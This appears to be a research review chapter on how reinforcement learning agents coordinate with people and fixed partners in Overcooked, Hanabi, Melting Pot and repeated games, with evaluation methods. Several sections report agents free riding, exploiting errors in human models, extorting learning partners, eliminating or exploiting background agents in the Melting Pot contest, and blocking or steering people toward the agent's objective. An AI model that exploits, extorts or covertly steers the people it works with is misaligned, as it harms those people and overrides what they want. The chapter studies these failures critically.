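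### Leaving the work to the partner

Carroll and colleagues saw free riding in Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen where each cook is closer to some of the work. From one of the two starting positions, the learner let the clone do most of the hard work. The researchers attributed this to poor training in that position. From the other position, the learner and the human proxy together outscored two copies of a self-play agent, which suggests that the proxy's half of the job is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

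With a shared reward, a learner can easily end up free riding. Suppose a clone can deliver five soups on its own and a well-coordinated pair can deliver eight. At the start of training, the learner moves almost at random, gets in the clone's way and cuts the total to four. If it stands in a corner instead, the total returns to five, so training reinforces standing there. To reach eight, the learner would have to find a long sequence of useful moves by chance, and it tries fewer of those moves as it learns to stay in the corner. Doing nothing is therefore the best policy that training finds, even though it isn't a best response to the clone.

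*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case from its version of Overcooked. In one test, an agent that acted at random scored higher than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of its competent frozen partners and the trained agents didn't.

Carroll and colleagues' remedy was to start with self-play, so that the learner could already cook when it was paired with the clone. Training with partners who can't manage alone, such as the early checkpoints in Strouse and colleagues' pool, also helps. But neither remedy works if the learner loses no reward by being idle. The reward in Overcooked depends on how many soups are made, not on who made them. If a pair can deliver eight soups either by dividing the work evenly or by leaving three quarters of it to the partner, both are best responses, and which one the learner picks up is a matter of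 chance. A person who has to fetch every onion may mind, so a designer who cares how the work is divided has to include that in the reward.

### Errors in a model of people

A clone learns from recordings of people playing with people. The learner plays differently and takes the clone into situations that the recordings don't cover, where its actions are more or less guesswork. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the resulting errors. For any policy π the learner might adopt,

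J(π, clone) = J(π, person) + error(π)

Training optimises π to maximise the left-hand side, so it favours policies that work well with people, but also policies for which the error happens to be large and positive.

Suppose the usual way of sharing a kitchen delivers five soups, whether the learner's partner is a person or the clone. The learner then tries standing in a doorway where nobody stood in the recordings. The clone happens to turn round and fetch plates, and the pair delivers six soups. A person would try to get through the doorway, and the pair would deliver only two. Training with the clone therefore teaches the learner to block the doorway.

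It is hard to say how often this happens, because Hu, Wu and colleagues only suspected it in Hanabi. The gap between Carroll and colleagues' learner and their "gold standard" agent doesn't settle it either, since that gap also includes ordinary mispredictions that the learner did not seek out.

Carroll and colleagues suggest having people play with the current learner from time to time and retraining the clone on those games. The new recordings would show people pushing at the doorway, so the trick would deliver two soups with the retrained clone as well, and the learner would drop it. Each round needs new volunteers, and the next learner may find a different flaw. They also suggest building in assumptions about how people think, such as that a cook keeps pursuing a goal. A model like that might push at the doorway even if nobody blocks it in the training data.

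They also suggest training with several models of people, which need not be accurate individually if together they cover what people do. If only one clone in five gives way at the doorway, the trick averages (6 + 4 × 2)/5 = 2.8 soups, and the usual way is better. If four in five share the flaw, the trick averages 5.2 soups and the learner still learns it. The models therefore have to make different mistakes, as Knott and colleagues' 20 clones apparently did. Even then, a learner with memory may try the trick briefly with every partner and continue only with the clone that gives way.

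A penalty for departing from human play, which Hu, Wu and colleagues applied mildly, keeps the learner in situations that the clone's training data covers. Suppose people block the doorway 1% of the time and otherwise share the kitchen as usual. If blocking is worth one soup more than sharing, the rule from Jacob and colleagues' search has the learner block 7% of the time when λ, the weight on the penalty, is 0.5, but more than 99% of the time when λ is 0.1. The penalty also discourages good moves that few people think of, such as passing onions over the counter in Counter Circuit.

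### Partners with different interests

With separate rewards, the learner can exploit its partner even if training works perfectly and the partner model is accurate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0, while each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, the learner earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating in every round, so its best response is always to defect.

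A partner who plays tit-for-tat makes defection costly. The threshold of two thirds in the earlier tit-for-tat example comes from comparing what three patterns of play are worth with a discount factor γ:

- steady cooperation: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)
- alternating defection and cooperation: 5 + 0γ + 5γ² + … = 5/(1 − γ²)
- permanent defection: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Steady cooperation is at least as good as alternation if 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3. It is at least as good as permanent defection if 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. A designer who checked only permanent defection would expect a learner with a discount factor of 0.6 to cooperate, but it would alternate. The lower threshold applies to a *grim reciprocator*, a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, because that partner won't resume cooperating if the learner alternates.

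A mixed pool gives a learner with memory a reason to find out whom it is playing. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, with no discounting. The learner defects in round one as a test and cooperates in round two. If its partner also cooperates in round two, the learner defects from then on. Otherwise it goes back to cooperating, and gives up only if the partner is still defecting in round three. The total scores are:

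| Partner | Always cooperating: learner | Always cooperating: partner | Testing first: learner | Testing first: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 48 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Grim reciprocator | 30 | 30 | 12 | 17 |

The test gains 18 points with an unconditional cooperator and loses 1 with tit-for-tat. If the pool contains only these two kinds of partner, and a share p are unconditional cooperators, the test raises the expected score when 18p > 1 − p, or when more than 1 partner in 19 is an unconditional cooperator. This threshold falls as games get longer. Over n rounds it is 1 in 2n − 1, which is 1 in 99 for 50 rounds.

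Variety alone can therefore teach an agent to find the people who tolerate abuse. Like a good ad hoc teammate, the learner works out its partner's type and responds to it, but here the response takes 27 points from the partner. Adding more kinds of partner may help or hurt. One grim reciprocator cancels the gain from one unconditional cooperator, so this test does not raise the learner's average score in a pool with at least as many grim reciprocators as unconditional cooperators.

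Changing the reward is more direct. If the learner counts each of its partner's points as w of its own, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 3 + 3w, so cooperating is worth more when w exceeds two thirds.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test suite in which most games mix common and conflicting interests. Each test scenario combines a small game world with a *background population* of frozen agents. The agents under test, the *focal population*, fill the remaining places. They can train in the world without limit, but they normally meet the background agents only in the test. The 2022 version has more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios.

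The researchers made the background agents by training networks to pursue particular events and, where necessary, chaining those networks together with simple rules. One of these agents cleans a polluted river only if others are cleaning it too. Some scenarios use a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, in which players commit by collecting "cooperate" or "defect" items before they meet. A two-player game usually has more than 50 meetings and ends at a random time, so players don't know which meeting is the last. Agapiou and colleagues' agents discount rewards by 0.99 per timestep, or about 0.82 over the 20 timesteps between meetings. Because this is well above two thirds, steady cooperation should be the best response to tit-for-tat.

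Their notes on the scenarios describe what earns a high score. With a partner that always cooperates, the learner does well by always defecting, but it doesn't know what kind of partner it has, and testing one may set off permanent retaliation. In a related game called Chicken, some partners forgive one aggressive move but not two, and according to the notes, the learner can maximise its score by taking advantage of each of them exactly once. In Territory, players claim walls for points and can eliminate one another. One scenario pairs the learner with eight players who do nothing. According to the notes, a learner that understands the game will claim a very large share of the walls, or all of them if it has eliminated everyone else first. Trained agents didn't always discover these strategies.

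One kind of agent in Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues call an exploiter, trains directly with the frozen partners it will meet. Each exploiter maximises its own reward in a single scenario, and the researchers use its score as a rough upper limit. In two worlds, selfishness kept the exploiters from reaching that limit. In Clean Up, food stops growing unless somebody cleans the river, and in Commons Harvest, apples don't grow back if players strip a patch bare. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters would do better in these worlds if they shared rewards within their group. When several learners play together, they can still lower one another's rewards, even though their other partners are frozen.

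The researchers also trained *prosocial* agents to maximise the average reward of everyone in training. Background agents generally earned more with these agents than with selfish ones, so a reward that includes others protects partners. But the prosocial agents usually earned less themselves. In two of the games, some of them did about as well as selfish agents in training and then much worse with strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this drop to the agents having learned only to cooperate, which left them open to defectors. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

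### What the contest rewarded

A public contest in 2023 ranked entries only by their focal agents' average reward, which gave entrants a strong incentive to find any strategy that scored well. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 hidden scenarios in four worlds. Entrants could study the background agents in 22 public scenarios and tune their entries to them, and the hidden scenarios were fairly similar to the public ones.

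The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning team's agents, which follow rules written separately for each world and were not trained. In Territory, they start with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the sequence as a background player, and try to eliminate it and take over its walls. Sabotaging partners in a training pool use the same kind of handshake to recognise their copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the winning agents prefer "defect" items and collect the others only if no "defect" items are in sight. Another top team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and defect on background players. It wrote that partners who retaliate only after a set number of defections encouraged it to defect.

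Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background agents badly off. In one recorded game, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share its territory. In Clean Up, some focal agents start cleaning the river to trigger a background agent that cleans when others do, then leave to eat apples while it works.

These are good examples of people exploiting fixed partners, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does. Hand-written entries did more harm than trained ones, and the organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players. The trained entries may have done less harm only because training had not found the same tricks. The organisers concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed measuring the background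 agents' rewards in a 2021 paper, two years before the contest, but the contest did not use those rewards to rank its entries.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results using labels for the social skills each scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following a convention. High-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of the labelled skills, and some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and convention following. The researchers think leading teams may have concentrated on situations where cooperation brought little advantage. But they inferred an entry's skills from its scores, not its behaviour, some labels apply to very few scenarios, and they dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores.

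The next contest used language-model agents in written scenarios such as haggling and organising a strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents did worse in scenarios that required them to persuade others or to discourage antisocial behaviour, and the lowest-scoring entries were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some test partners were irrational and open to exploitation, but an average score doesn't show how often agents took advantage of them. All the entries ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the results are also a poor guide to what current models would do.

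### Learners that expect their partner to learn

A learner trained with a frozen unconditional cooperator never finds out that people stop cooperating with someone who always defects. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds that consequence into training. If θ₁ stands for the learner's policy, θ₂ for its partner's, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards, the learner maximises

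V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∇V₂)

where ∇V₂ is the direction in which a change to θ₂ would raise the partner's own reward fastest, and η is the size of the partner's next learning step. The learner therefore asks how well its policy will do after the partner has reacted to it. Setting η to zero gives back ordinary training with a fixed partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated, whereas pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting.

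A learner that expects its partner to learn can still treat it unfairly. Suppose the partner moves first in each round. The learner answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation a fraction c of the time. When the partner cooperates, it earns 3c on average and the learner earns 5 − 2c. When it defects, both earn 1. If the partner is frozen and always cooperates, the learner does best with c at zero and earns 5. A partner that learns will keep cooperating only if 3c is more than 1, so the learner does best by setting c just above one third. It then earns about 4.3 a round, while the partner earns barely more than it would from mutual defection.

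More powerful successors have learned this kind of extortion. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (Lu et al., 2022) treats a partner's whole learning process as one long game and learns to steer that process. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort ordinary learners, but two agents using the method cooperated when trained together.

Mirsky and colleagues use the term "leading" for ad hoc teamwork methods that influence partners who adapt. In some, the learner assumes that its teammates always play a best response to what they last saw, and plans a series of moves that brings the team to a better joint arrangement. In others, it learns from experience how a teammate's strategy changes between meetings. Teammates in ad hoc teamwork are assumed to share an objective, so a learner has no reason to extort its teammate for points, but it could still lead the teammate into doing most of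 the work.

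## What does a fixed partner fail to teach about people who adapt?

In Cramped Room, the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues tested always tried to carry finished soup to the hatch by going right and then down, even if a person was standing in the top right corner and going down first would have worked too. People learned the agents' route and kept clear of the corner, which probably helped the agents' scores.

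The clone-trained agent couldn't learn about this kind of adjustment. Its training partner chose each action from the current state of the kitchen, so apart from a rule for getting unstuck, it responded to a tenth collision the same way it responded to the first. An agent trained this way can learn to walk around people without learning that they will start walking around it.

Fixed partners can react, as tit-for-tat does, but the usual ones adapt very little. Clones mostly have no memory, and self-play checkpoints were trained only with copies of themselves, which gave them little incentive to adjust to anyone else. TALENTS trained for partners who switch strategy, but in its test the partner switched halfway through the game regardless of what the learner did. Carroll and colleagues left it to future work to model people who learn, either with recurrent networks or with an explicit model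 of how people learn.

### When both partners follow

The ten-round lever game shows how a strategy that works with fixed partners can fail with a partner that adapts. Suppose there are nine frozen partners, and each always pulls a different one of the nine better levers. The learner does best by copying its partner's last pull, for an expected 9.11 points. But if two of these learners play together and start on levers 4 and 7, each copies the other, and they keep swapping levers until the game ends. They score only if they happen to match in the first round, so their expected total is 10/9, or 1.11, the same as a learner with no memory would get.

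Suppose instead that after a miss each player tosses a coin to decide whether to keep its own lever or switch to the other's. If both keep or both switch, they miss again. If exactly one switches, they match, and this happens half the time. Once they match, they stay together. Their expected score is

10 − (8/9) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2⁹) = 8.22

The expected scores for each pairing are:

| | Partner holds its lever | Partner copies | Partner tosses a coin |
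|---|---|---|---|
| Learner holds its lever | 1.11 | 9.11 | 8.22 |
| Learner copies | 9.11 | 1.11 | 8.22 |
| Learner tosses a coin | 8.22 | 8.22 | 8.22 |

Tossing a coin loses 0.89 points with a fixed partner but gains 7.11 with one who copies. A learner trained only with fixed partners never experiences that gain.

Adding frozen copiers to the pool is of limited help. The agent could then learn to copy once and, if the two players swap levers, hold from then on. This rule scores 9.11 with partners who hold and 8.22 with partners who copy. But two agents using it would both copy, then both hold, and miss for the rest of the game. After a miss, each sees the mirror image of what the other sees, so under any deterministic rule they share, both make the same choice. Training with frozen partners never requires randomness, because against any fixed pool some deterministic rule does at least as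 well as the best random one. The two agents could escape by both pulling the odd lever, but no partner in this pool pulls it.

This case is extreme, because two cooks in Overcooked rarely mirror each other exactly, and if one reaches the doorway a moment earlier, that may be enough to settle who goes first. People also hesitate, which breaks ties more or less at random. Still, one cook has to keep going and the other has to give way, and a learner whose partners always keep going gets no practice in deciding which to do.

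### Leading a teammate

If the other player is known to follow, the learner can choose where to take it. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, work out how to do this when the teammate always plays the best response to the leader's recent actions. One of their examples is a common-payoff game with these scores:

| | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 | Teammate plays 3 |
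|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts with both playing 1, for 25 points a round. If the teammate always plays 1, the leader can do no better than stay there. If the teammate responds to the leader's last action, the leader can get the pair to 40 points a round. It could switch straight to 3, scoring 0 for one round before the teammate catches up. It could also go through 2, scoring 10, then 33, then 40. Including the 15 points lost in the opening round, the direct route scores 55 points less than getting 40 every round from the start, and the gradual route scores 52 less. Either way, by the third round after leaving 25, the pair has more points in total than if it had stayed.

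The best route depends on how much the teammate remembers. If it responds to the leader's last three actions, the leader has to play action 3 twice before the teammate moves, and the total loss is 95 on the direct route and 96 on the gradual one. The paper gives 106 for the gradual route, but it counts the opening loss as 25 instead of 15. A leader that misjudges its teammate's memory may therefore pick the wrong route, though in this game it would lose very little by doing so.

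Games with more actions are more likely to have a starting point from which gradual leading beats the direct route. Among Stone and colleagues' randomly generated games, 44 in 1,000 had such a starting point when each player had three actions, and 928 in 1,000 did when each had ten. The calculation takes much longer when the teammate remembers more moves. In under 30 seconds, their program could solve games with 60 actions per player if the teammate remembered one move, but only four actions per player if it remembered five.

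The teammate who always plays 1 and the one who responds both follow fixed rules. But a learner trained with the first would conclude that 25 is the highest possible payoff in the game, while a learner trained with the second could discover how to lead.

Leading gets harder in larger teams. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) gives an example with one leader and two followers. The team is earning 8 and would earn 20 if both followers switched actions, but only 4 or 6 if only one did. Each follower expects the other to repeat its last action, so neither switches, and nothing the leader does can change that.

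The leader may also be wrong about who is following. Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, study teams in which a teammate may also be trying to lead. Mistaking a leader for a follower only delays a team of two with one best outcome, but it can permanently lower the score of a team of four. In one example, the team alternates between scores of 1 and 6 after this mistake, when it could have had 20 every round. Agmon and colleagues propose that the leader weigh the possibilities by their long-run results, and consider the points lost in getting there only to break ties. If the teammate has an 80% chance of being a leader, the right first move in this example is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 points a round, compared with 6.8 for the other move.

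All of this assumes that the leader knows the scores and roughly how its teammates respond. It also helps that two leaders would have a single best outcome to aim for. The lever game has nine equally good outcomes, so two leaders would each hold a different lever and wait for the other to switch.

### Partners who change between games

A learner that doesn't know how its partner will respond can try to learn it. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, assume that the other player keeps to one strategy during a game and then changes it in response to what happened. Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), compresses the record of the last game into a few numbers that predict the other player's next strategy. The learner chooses its actions with those numbers in view, and training maximises

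Σ_i γ^i · E[reward in game i]

over a whole series of games. Because what the learner does in one game affects the strategy it faces in the next, it can profit from giving up some reward now.

In a test of LILI, two robot arms played air hockey. The striker avoided shooting where the blocker had made its last block. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. One trained by a standard algorithm, with no model of the striker, learned to guard one half of the board and stopped 44%. A blocker trained with LILI stopped 91%. The blocker also got a bonus for blocks on the left, and with LILI the striker shot left 41% of the time. This striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could shoot left at most half the time. With a version of LILI that considered only the current game, the shots were spread evenly.

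This is good evidence that a learner can steer an opponent, but the opponent was a program that adapted by a fixed rule. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test LILI with people but found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, so it missed when people's shots were imperfect. One expert did play against the version that doesn't try to influence its opponent. That version blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard algorithm. The test shows some ability to anticipate a person's changes, but it doesn't measure the ability to influence them.

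Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, take a different approach to a partner who keeps changing, which is to get the partner to stop. In their example from beach volleyball, the ball is falling between two teammates who keep changing their minds about who should take it. One steps back, and the other now knows to go for the ball. Their method, SILI, adds a reward for keeping the partner's strategy the same from one game to the next:

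total reward = (1 − β) · task reward − β · change in the partner's predicted strategy

In one of the seven simulated tasks, a speaker uses a code to name the listener's destination, and it keeps changing the code unless the listener comes close to it. The SILI listener learned to make a detour past the speaker, which kept the code the same and let the listener learn what the words meant. It did better than a listener that was given the speaker's current code but learned less reliably to keep it stable.

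SILI in effect turns an adapting partner into a fixed one, which makes the learner's job easier but may not suit the partner. The added reward treats any stable strategy as good, including that of a person who has given up trying to get past an agent that won't yield. Wang and colleagues used only partners with hand-written rules and left how to stabilise a person's behaviour to future work.

A partner may also change the way it adapts. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* tests this in a 2022 experiment where the learner chases a target around a circle. After each game, there was a 1% chance that the target would start responding to the learner in a new way, which gave about 300 different ways over 30,000 games. LILI and SILI did no better than an algorithm with no model of the target. A method introduced in *RILI* (2022), which looks at a longer history of games, eventually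 matched an agent that could see the target's strategy directly. A learner trained with partners that all adapt in one way can be as badly prepared for a different way of adapting as a learner trained with frozen partners that share one convention is for a new convention.

### Influence learned from recordings

Recordings of people playing together contain examples of people adapting to each other, but a clone with no memory can't reproduce much of that adaptation. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use such recordings without building a partner. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded games to estimate how much reward each action leads to. Their version lowers its estimates for actions the recordings don't cover.

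In the first experiment, the team earned double in Asymmetric Advantages if the person delivered the soup. None of the recordings showed a player successfully getting a partner to do this, but in some a player put a plate down on a counter, and in others a player picked up a nearby plate. The learner combined these behaviours by leaving a plate near its partner and going off to fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped an onion to go and plate the soup. With ten people and 30 games per method in each kitchen, the learner outscored both clones of the recorded players and a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

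The second experiment was about changing what people do for the rest of the game. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The learner estimated its partner's current strategy from recent play, and if the person seemed to be heading for the onions, it stood in the way until they turned to the tomatoes, then went back to work. The learner did better than versions that ignored the partner's past behaviour and than one that had the same history but didn't learn a separate summary of the partner's strategy.

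To check that the gain came from influence, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents did about equally well with it, so the better agent wasn't simply better at cooking. This check is the most convincing part of the study. They also report that teams scored much more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100, but that is weaker evidence, because every game starts with empty pots and people improve with practice. The sample was also small, and the same ten people took part in both experiments.

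### Helping people or steering them

Blocking the onions helps someone who doesn't know that tomatoes are worth double, but it obstructs someone who wants to make onion soup. The learner would behave the same way in both cases, because its reward depends on the number of soups and not on what the person wants. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword" for this reason. An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one with the wrong objective will make people better at the wrong thing. They point to recommender systems that waste people's time, and suggest that agents need to be properly uncertain about what people want.

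The means of influence matter as well as the goal. A person can ignore a plate on the counter but can't walk through a cook standing in front of the onions. Some influence also depends on the person not noticing it. Xie and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that gains a speeding driver's trust over several trips so that it can slow the driver down near roadworks. The purpose is good, but the driver might still object to being managed, and the same training would work for a worse purpose.

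Agents can't simply avoid influencing people. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had no model of their partners and no aim of changing them, yet people learned to keep out of their way. An agent that always accommodates its partner also has an effect, because it leaves in place a poor habit that it might have corrected by putting a plate in the right spot. A designer can have the agent offer options rather than remove them, and back off when the person resists. But the designer would have to add these restraints, because a score shared by the team doesn't reward them.

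### Settling on a convention during play

Sometimes neither player has a convention the other could know, so they have to make one up as they play. Gessler and colleagues call this test-time protocol formation. The two Test-Time kitchens in OvercookedV2 require it because the cooks can check what a signal means only by seeing whether the soup was right.

Suppose there are two recipes, and the informed cook signals one by standing on the left and the other by standing on the right. A stranger is equally likely to mean either recipe by "left". A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. If the other cook's policy ignores history, it interprets "left" the same way all game and is right with half of all strangers, so its average score is zero. Training cannot raise that average unless the cook learns to leave itself a reminder, such as a plate on a particular counter, which serves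 as external memory. A cook that remembers the result of the first soup knows the code from then on, and averages a total of 180 points over ten soups.

Memory is necessary here but not sufficient. Gessler and colleagues' agents had recurrent networks, but the self-play agents still failed with unfamiliar partners. In self-play, both copies learn the same code over many games, so an agent gains nothing from checking whether its current partner uses it. A pool of frozen partners could teach an agent to check, if the partners used different codes and each kept to its own. The Fictitious Co-Play agents in these kitchens barely learned to check, though programs written by language models later did far better.

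But a frozen pool of that sort would again contain only partners who don't adapt. Suppose the first soup is wrong and both cooks try to fix it. The informed cook swaps its two signals, and the other cook swaps how it reads them. The next soup is wrong too because both cooks changed at once, which is also why two followers miss in the lever game. Unlike the lever players, the cooks have different roles, so they could both assume that whoever sees the recipe keeps the code and the other cook adjusts. That assumption is itself a convention, though a stranger is more likely to guess it than to guess what "left" means.

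## Do scores show whether an agent accommodates people?

A team's score doesn't show which partner accommodated the other. Two cooks who must agree on a code for the recipe earn the same score whichever of them gives up its own version, and two who meet at a doorway earn the same score whichever of them steps aside. If a person and an agent deliver eight soups together, the agent may have stepped aside each time they met, or the person may have learned to. Researchers still judge agents mainly by team scores. These are easiest to collect by pairing agents with one another and hardest to collect by pairing them with people, and either kind can be high even if the agent never accommodates its partner.

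### Cross-play between training runs

A high cross-play score proves that separate runs of a training method didn't end in clashing habits. But every run may have learned the same habit, as may have happened in Cramped Room. Suppose a share q of runs produce agents that always go clockwise around the stove, and the rest produce agents that always go counterclockwise. Two agents from different runs go the same way with probability

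q² + (1 − q)²

Cross-play is 50% when q is 0.5 and 90.5% when q is 0.95. If people are evenly divided between the two directions, an agent matches a person half the time in either case, so nearly doubling cross-play leaves people no better off.

Similarly, in Hanabi, agents that did better in cross-play sometimes did worse with human proxies. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, ordinary self-play agents averaged 15.6 points in cross-play and 13.6 with the proxies. Agents trained with a higher entropy coefficient did far better in cross-play but about two points worse with the proxies. A second version of Off-Belief Learning, with a different learning algorithm and more rounds, scored slightly higher than the first version in cross-play but nearly five points lower with the proxies.

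Jha and colleagues worried that the agents from all their seeds might rotate clockwise, so they also paired agents from different training methods. They treated the table of scores as a game in which each player picks a method, and simulated a population that shifts towards whichever methods score best. The population moved towards their own method or its fine-tuned version. This is a harder test than cross-play within one method, but the result depends on which methods are in the table, and agents trained by different methods can also share a habit.

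### Partners built for the test

Researchers often test an agent with artificial partners that it never trained with. These partners may still resemble the ones from training, as when an agent trained with frozen self-play agents is tested with new self-play agents. To avoid this overlap, *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a toolkit for making test partners. It gives each partner a random preference for certain events, much as Hidden-Utility Self-Play does for training partners, but always adds this preference to the ordinary reward. Each partner trains with a companion, which serves as an estimate of the best response to that partner.

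In line with the coverage argument, the toolkit selects partners whose best responses differ. It counts the events in each best response's games, compares these counts in a similarity matrix, and looks for the set of partners whose matrix has the largest determinant. For two partners, if the vectors of counts are scaled to length 1 and have similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is zero if the two best responses behave identically, and the second partner then adds nothing to the test.

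Wang and colleagues then divide the learner's score with each partner by the best response's score, much as *JaxAHT* does, and call the result best-response proximity. They average only the middle half of the results and recommend reporting the range of that same half alongside the average, so a learner that fails completely with one partner in five could still look good.

To check the toolkit, they had people play with agents from five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, and compared the ranking of the scores with the rankings that different test partners gave. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Every set of test partners put self-play last, as the games with people did, which makes the agreement look better than it is. The last two columns therefore leave self-play out:

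| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, four methods | Counter Circuit, four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Human proxies | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Self-play agents | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

In Counter Circuit, self-play partners produced nearly the reverse of the ranking found with people, which is a good reason not to rely on them for evaluation. The evidence for ZSC-Eval is weaker because it comes from only five methods and two kitchens. One of those methods was Hidden-Utility Self-Play itself, so the toolkit has a version of the overlap its designers warn about. Even perfect agreement would show only that the toolkit predicts scores with people, not whether the agent or the person adjusted.

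Knott and colleagues look at what the agent does instead. They borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering: put the agent in a specific situation where any sensible cook would know what to do, and check whether it does it. Their Overcooked suite has three groups of tests:

- Odd kitchens. Somebody has left a finished soup on a counter, for example, and the agent should deliver it.
- Awkward partners. If the agent is in its partner's way, it should move. If both are carrying the same thing and the partner is closer to using it, the agent should put its own down.
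- Partners it has to watch for a while. If the partner stands still or acts at random, the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

The second group comes closest to measuring accommodation. Each situation has several slightly different starting positions, and the agent gets 50 attempts. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planning program at its most capable settings passed 86% of the first group, 95% of the second and 75% of the third. The 75% is suspicious because the program has no memory except a rule for getting unstuck. Passing the third group's tests evidently doesn't require noticing that the partner has stopped, and a cook that always does every job itself might pass them too.

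Test results often conflicted with average scores. When Knott and colleagues started training games from positions in human recordings, the agents passed more tests. But their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so the average alone gave no reason to train this way.

Knott and colleagues left out situations where the right move depends on the partner's preferences. If the partner's hands are empty, for example, fetching a plate and fetching an onion can both be correct. There were few such situations, and leaving them out kept the scoring simple, but they are where accommodating a partner differs most from just playing well.

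### Bots that imitate Hanabi players

A human proxy is a better test if nobody can train against it. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep the four Hanabi proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge on their own server. Entrants register an evaluation in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, and the results go on a public leaderboard.

The proxies pass several checks. In two-player games, they pick the move a person actually made 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones they started from. When a hint is available, they give one on 45% to 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. They are also much steadier than the clones. Two copies of a two-player clone lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games, while two copies of a proxy almost never did.

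A high score with these proxies is good evidence that an agent can work with the conventions of one online community, but weaker evidence that it can work with people in general. Results can differ even between two stand-ins for that community. Off-Belief Learning and GPT-6 Astra's rules-only programs ranked in one order with the proxies and in the opposite order with the players' own program.

Entrants can also have their agents predict human moves, and the results show that imitating people has little to do with working well with them. Among the two-player agents, the plain clone predicted people best but scored worst with the proxies. The best response to a clone was one of the worst predictors, yet only Off-Belief Learning scored higher. A median score can also hide many poor games. Other-Play had a median of 19 but a mean of 13.9, so the worse half of its games must have averaged less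 than 9 points.

The proxies have memory, so they can respond within a game when their partner doesn't follow the usual conventions. But they start every game afresh, whereas a person whose hints were misunderstood in one game gives different hints in later ones. An agent that people could learn to work with may therefore score too low with a proxy, and the score doesn't measure how much people would have to learn.

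### When people dislike a partner they score well with

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program. They varied the order and didn't tell people which agent they were playing with. Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = .709), though a sample this small could miss a modest difference. Scores rose from the first three games to the last three (p = .009). Neither agent learned between games, so the improvement must have come from the people.

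Their opinions of the agents differed much more. People preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and understood it better. The three who reached 24 points, one short of perfect, in a game with Other-Play all stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

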